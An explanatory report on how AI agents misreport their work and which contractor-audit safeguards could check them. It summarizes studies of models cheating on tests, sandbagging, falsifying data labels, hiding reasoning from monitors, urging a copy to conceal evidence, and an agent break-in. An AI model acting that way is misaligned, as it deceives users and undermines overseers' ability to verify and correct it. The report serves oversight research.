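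An AI judge can do better if it is given the log and told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, a list of the common kinds of false claim and asked it to compare each report with the log. It scored 93 percent on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The same team designed the detector and wrote the labels it was scored against, so it might do worse on labels written by others.

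Developers now test for false reports before releasing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra did at the highest reasoning setting. When the search tool was missing, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, so the ratios between the two models are more informative than the rates themselves. Smyth and colleagues tested Sol but not Astra, so their experiment can't confirm the improvement.

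### When a passed test is the claim

An agent can also falsely claim success without a written statement, by getting its work to pass a test it should have failed. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

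METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts.

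| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three are based on the same work by the same model. Even the lowest assumes that METR caught all the cheating, because any it missed would have counted as a success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Although METR is an independent evaluator, it relied partly on benchmark scores shared by Sol's developer, OpenAI, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

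Most of this cheating was probably not error, since a model is unlikely to extract a hidden answer by accident. METR noted that its instructions and prompts can affect how often models cheat. A model might treat a loophole as allowed if the task doesn't clearly forbid it, so a high rate of cheating doesn't directly measure intent to deceive.

### Predictions of success

Contractors' cost forecasts became more accurate as the work went on, but agents' predictions don't reliably improve in the same way. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Other copies of each model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the chance of success at several points.

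| Model | Tasks completed | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate on seeing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The copies that watched the work in progress became less confident, but they doubted successful attempts about as much as failed ones. The copies that saw only the finished work were confident again. The final estimates implied that GPT-5.2 Codex would solve 73 of the 100 tasks, but it solved 35.

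An average estimate that is too high is fairly easy to correct. For the GPT model, the researchers could remove nearly all of the bias by adjusting the estimates to match its record. But this correction can't show which solutions work. Given one success and one failure picked at random, a useful estimator should nearly always give the success a higher probability. After seeing the finished work, the three models did so only 51 to 58 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 percent. They did slightly better before any work began, at 53 to 64 percent, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is.

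Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, lowered the average estimates by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points, but they were still far too high. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed solutions than for successful ones, so looking for bugs may have helped them tell the two apart. GPT's estimates fell equally for both, so it had only become more pessimistic.

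These copies were reviewing someone else's work, so the experiment arguably doesn't quite test self-assessment. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) asked models about their own chances of success and found that all of them were overconfident. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though newer Claude models were. The models' decisions about which tasks to take were roughly rational given their inflated estimates.

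*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents' stated confidence exceeded their actual success but was useful for ranking tasks. Estimating the chance of success from the run itself may work better than asking the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, did this using features of the whole run and beat the methods they compared it with on eight benchmarks. This resembles computing a forecast from a contractor's cost performance index instead of accepting the contractor's own estimate.

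Of the four kinds of report, predictions offer the clearest evidence of overconfidence, because researchers can compare many estimates with outcomes. Predictions offer almost no evidence of deception, though, since a model that had learned to sound confident to please its user would give the same estimates as one that was bad at judging its work.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning isn't addressed to the user, so it can contain things that the final report leaves out. A log might show that an agent skipped a test, and the chain of thought might show whether it forgot the test or expected it to fail. OpenAI similarly says that monitors that see only a model's actions have difficulty distinguishing honest mistakes from deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging.

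In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a second model can work out what a model did, and why, from the evidence it leaves.

OpenAI measures this by giving Astra tasks where the right answer about its behavior is known, then asking the monitor about that behavior. In one set of medical questions, the prompt includes a patient's opinion, and the monitor has to work out whether it influenced the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. In this test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so its reports to the user were more candid, but its reasoning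 was less candid than Sol's.

Much of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and sometimes empty, and when OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap with Sol largely closed on several tests. Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning, so it may need to write less. This would make it harder to monitor even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

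OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments), Astra followed them 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. A model that can do this on request might also be able to shape its reasoning to evade a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

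The decline also weakens some of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks and used a monitor to flag misbehavior. The monitor flagged minor problems in 13.6 percent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 percent of Sol's, with decreases in categories that included deception and concealed uncertainty. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, so a model that reveals less there could get fewer flags without behaving any better. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop reflects better behavior. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. That is one researcher's suspicion, and OpenAI's overall view is that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

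### Answers to a direct question

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit when it hasn't followed instructions. The model first answers the user, then receives a request for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits affects the score of its original answer.

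In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, and some of the counts were wrong. When asked to confess, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all responses, not just those with violations. The model would therefore have failed to admit about 11 percent of its violations if it had misbehaved in 40 percent of responses, and 44 percent if it had misbehaved in 10 percent.

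OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Confessions may therefore be better at exposing deliberate shortcuts than errors, since an agent that wrongly believes it has fixed a database wouldn't know to report the failure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also says that a model might honestly answer the questions researchers ask but never mention a problem they didn't know to ask about.

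They also found that training generally made the model more likely to admit its misbehavior and count it as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, where the model had a reason to score low because a score above a threshold would stop its release. After training, it usually admitted submitting wrong answers but often didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool when they secretly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this cut the share of successful attacks that went undetected from 56 to 6 percent. Although the training used misbehavior that the researchers had instructed, the agents also learned to report uninstructed misbehavior.

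Models without such training may stick to a false report. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before release, gave it a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

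Random error wouldn't normally disappear because someone explained the consequences, so the experiment is stronger evidence of deception than a simple mismatch between a report and a log. However, the explanation might also have made the model more careful. Apollo thought the low rates were weak evidence of how Astra behaves in general. In about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

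### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader sees only the final report, a model gets the same score for doing the work as for convincingly claiming to have done it. On an easy task, doing the work takes little more effort than claiming to have done it, but the work takes more effort as tasks get longer, while the claim does not. A report that admits a gap might even score lower than one that hides it.

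Smyth and colleagues think this pressure could explain their results but did not test it. OpenAI has attributed its earlier o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 94 percent of the reviews they left incomplete.

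False reports of success could also arise without a fooled grader. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did what they reported, training would never have taught them the difference between finishing and claiming to finish. The problem would appear only later, on harder tasks. Advani's results complicate both explanations, because he found more false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be done after barely exploring.

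In a more direct test, OpenAI researchers studying confessions deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader with false word counts, so the grader got worse at spotting violations in the answers. The researchers used the same grader for the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

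Barak and colleagues explain the difference with expected rewards. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader then has the higher expected reward. When the model has to confess afterward, a false story might again succeed half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and easy to check. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. The same kind of training can therefore produce a false summary or an honest confession, depending on which the grader is more likely to accept.

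The argument works best when the model can point to evidence of what it did, as with a false word count, and less well when the violation is a motive. OpenAI also describes the experiment as a small proof of concept. But graders are not always easy to fool. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which the same persuasive but empty answer was given to every question, and an AI judge preferred it in less than 1 percent of comparisons.

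A drop in visible misbehavior may not mean that models are misbehaving less. If developers penalize models for writing down bad intentions, the models may stop having them or just stop writing them down. METR was therefore partly reassured that Sol's cheating was easy to see, and it praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. It warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about cases where a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

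Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded during training may not be enough to keep it reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra became better able to control its chain of thought during reinforcement learning, although the company is "fairly confident" that no significant part of the training graded that text directly. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

A controlled experiment could test in the same way whether scoring leads models to overstate their work in summaries. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, with a grader that checks the full log for one copy and only the final report for the other. If the second copy more often claimed work it hadn't done, the way developers score reports would be at least part of the cause.

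## Which contractor safeguards carry over to AI agents' reports

Researchers could catch agents' false reports because they had a log that the agent hadn't written. Many safeguards on defense contracts also rely on records that someone can compare with the contractor's claims. AI developers haven't adopted these safeguards as a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used the analogy of bank examiners, according to a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The comparison with defense contractors is an inference from the evidence on contractors and on agents, and nobody has tested most of it.

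### Facts the log can supply

TINA's distinction between facts and judgements suits AI agents' reports well. When a coding agent tries to fix a bug, the factual part of its report would list the files it changed, the tests it ran, and the time and result of each test. Its belief that the bug is gone would go in a separate part, marked as a judgement.

The requirement that certified data be accurate, complete and current is also useful. If an agent's tests pass at 2:10 and it edits another file at 2:25, a report at 2:30 that the tests pass is accurate about the earlier run but out of date. If the same tests had failed twice before passing, with no change to the code in between, a complete report would include the failures, because an unreliable test may be hiding a fault. Completeness matters a lot because agents in the file-review experiment often left gaps out of their reports without saying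 anything false.

An agent's signature on the factual part of its report would add little, because nobody can prosecute an agent. But the software that runs the agent can fill in that part from the log, so the user has to trust the agent only for its judgements. A log can show that 40 tests passed without showing that they cover the bug. The agent may also have written an easy test and truthfully reported passing it, so the report should list who wrote each test.

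Users also have to keep the logs. The Navy gave up much of one refund claim because it had no records to counter a contractor's notebook. A user who deletes logs after a week would likewise have no records to check an agent's report against if a fault appeared a month later.

### Who pays for a false report

Refunds and penalties work on contractors because contractors have money to lose. An agent owns nothing, so the cost has to fall on the company that sells it or the company that trained it.

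Suppose a vendor charges for each completed task and a customer rechecks one task in five. If the vendor refunds only the false reports the customer finds, it keeps 80 percent of the money it charged for false work. Under the formula for defective pricing, X × (1 − pm), a vendor with a 20 percent chance of being caught loses money on false reports only if it repays more than five times the price. The customer could reach that break-even point by applying the sample's result to the whole batch, so that one false report among 10 rechecked tasks would mean a refund for 5 tasks in a batch of 50. Most vendors probably wouldn't be cheating on purpose, but the refund would give them a reason to sell agents that report accurately.

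Developers can also attach consequences to false reports during training by scoring a false claim of success below an honest admission of failure. This is the nearest equivalent to penalizing the agent itself. OpenAI's experiments with confessions suggest that this can work when an admission is easy to check. Penalizing an admitted failure as heavily as a false claim would encourage bluffing.

State law imposes some consequences on developers. From January 2027, Illinois Senate Bill 315 prohibits them from materially misrepresenting catastrophic risks or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From 2028 they must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer outside a controlled test to evade oversight, in a way that shows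 a materially higher risk of catastrophe, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. A coding agent's false claim that its tests passed would rarely count as a serious incident.

Illinois's AI accountability bill caps civil penalties at $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one penalty would cost them less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. California has sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit could make a developer liable for its agents'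 actions but may not settle who is liable for their reports.

### Limits that count small steps together

Nearly all of TransDigm's contracts were too small to require certified data, partly because the department bought the same parts in separate orders. An agent can also stay under a limit by splitting its purchases. If a company requires approval only for orders over $500, its purchasing agent can spend $18,000 without approval by placing 40 orders of $450. A second limit of $2,000 a week would stop it at the fifth order.

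The agent may not be evading anything, since working in small steps is often sensible. The weekly total should therefore apply whatever the reason for the split. It should also include spending by any agents the first one delegates to, because otherwise the total would restart at zero with each new agent.

Size is also a poor guide to harm, since a one-line command can delete a database. Actions that are hard to undo need approval even if they are small. Too many requests are also a problem, because a reviewer who gets 50 a day may approve them unread. Pratt & Whitney's data did not protect the Air Force when nobody had read it.

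### Forecasting from past results

The earned value formulas carry over with little change. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to do 40 similar tasks. After 6 hours it has finished 12 and reports that it will finish on time. To do that, it would have to complete the other 28 tasks in 4 hours, or 7 an hour, when it has averaged 2 an hour so far. At its past rate it needs another 14 hours, for a total of 20.

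This forecast depends on an accurate count of finished tasks. If 2 of the 12 tasks reported as finished are not, the agent has done 10 tasks in 6 hours. At that rate the remaining 30 will take 18 hours, which raises the total to 24. The later tasks may also be harder, as they often are in contracts.

A user can estimate an agent's chance of success from how often the same model has succeeded on similar tasks that someone checked. This would usually be a better guide than the agent's own estimate, which is likely to be too high. However, a new version of the model needs a new record, and an average doesn't show which tasks will fail.

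People's estimates of their own work need the same treatment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two findings from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, because people can finish their own tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company as much. A forecast of the company's progress based on the staff's estimate would therefore have been far off.

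### Rechecking 10 tasks out of 50

Approving a reporting system does not replace inspecting the work. For an agent, approving the system might mean confirming that the log records every command and that the required tests run. Inspecting the work means opening some of the tasks the agent reported as finished and checking that they are.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has completed 50 tasks, and 5 of those reports are false. A reviewer picks 10 tasks at random and rechecks them. The chance that the first is sound is 45 in 50. If it is, the chance that the next is sound is 44 in 49, and so on. The chance that all 10 are sound is:

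45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41 ≈ 0.31

The reviewer therefore has about a 69 percent chance of picking at least one falsely reported task. The table shows how that chance changes with the sample size and the number of false reports.

| Tasks rechecked | 1 of 50 false | 5 of 50 false | 10 of 50 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 42% | 69% |
| 10 | 20% | 69% | 92% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% | Over 99% |

A sample of 10 contains one of the five false tasks on average, so a reviewer who corrects only the false tasks in the sample would leave four. Rechecking all 50 tasks whenever the sample contains a false one is better, because false tasks then remain only when the sample misses all five. An average of about 1.6 false tasks would remain. Under this rule, the reviewer rechecks 10 tasks if the agent has been accurate and an average of about 38 if five are false.

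Small samples also become more informative over time. If the agent delivers a batch like this every week, the chance that four samples in a row miss every false task is under 1 percent. If each batch has only one false task, that chance is 41 percent, so occasional false reports can go unnoticed for months.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every false task and picks the sample after the agent has reported, unlike the DCAA office that told a contractor in advance which period it would examine. Before the review, software can compare all 50 reports with the log, which would catch a claimed test that never ran. The reviewer could then concentrate on mistakes that the log doesn't show.

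### What is easier with an agent, and what is different

An agent's log is usually more complete than a contractor's files, and a checker can search all of it in minutes. An even bigger advantage is that researchers can give a model the same job 20 times to see how often its reports are wrong, which can show whether an error is habitual or accidental. Nobody could have had Lockheed repeat its work on the F-35 for this purpose. A checker can also plant a known defect in the work and see whether the agent's report mentions it.

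These advantages have limits. A model may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently, and a log is reliable only if it is stored where the agent can't edit it.

The comparison does not hold for motive and identity. An auditor can predict from a contractor's incentives whether it will overstate or understate its numbers, but an agent's tendencies come from its training, and nobody can reliably predict the direction of its errors. The law can also treat a company as one party that knows what its departments know and remains liable for years, whereas an agent may exist as thousands of copies that share no memory, and its developer may replace the model within months. The copies can share a flaw, which may produce false reports for thousands of customers at once. However, a customer is less dependent on one agent than a buyer is on a sole supplier, because it can often give the same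 task to a competing model.

### Keeping the checker independent

A company that rewards reviewers for the number of agents' tasks they approve could repeat the mistake DCAA made with its output targets. If the reviewer is another AI model, it may have the same blind spots as the agent because of its training. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same model were overconfident about finished work. A developer that uses its own models to rate how much of its research they have automated has the same problem.

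Developers' reports about themselves also need outside checks. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and cited a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which a reader of the published report couldn't have discovered. METR also found the survey too small and too crude to show much, but still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

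In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see a company's procedures, for example to check whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

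Outside evaluators' access varies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

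Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and cites an open letter from evaluators arguing against such ties. Under Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on Anthropic, but it would still have an interest in protecting their joint business.

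OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom than chief executive Sam Altman promised when he said they would get "employee-like access". Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides what else they may see, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

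Apollo Research faces a stricter rule on interviews. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Under such a rule, GAO would have needed other evidence before publishing much of what DCAA's auditors told it.

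Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Goodfire, one of the evaluators, will publish findings but will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, much as DCAA worked mainly for the officials who used its audits.

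An evaluator with deep access may still be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

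There are also few evaluators. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". DCAA tested too little even with thousands of auditors, so a small team will have to choose carefully what to sample.

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 commits each of them to an independent external auditor or evaluator. It creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and names no common auditor or single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). A company that picks its own auditor can replace one it finds too critical, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

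Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, much as DCMA checks whether contractors follow their own system descriptions. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, although the law specifies the topics a framework must cover. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Standards would help, but DCAA had detailed ones and its managers overrode them. The state will get the full audit reports, and its attorney general can seek penalties, whereas the accord has companies report to committees of their own boards.
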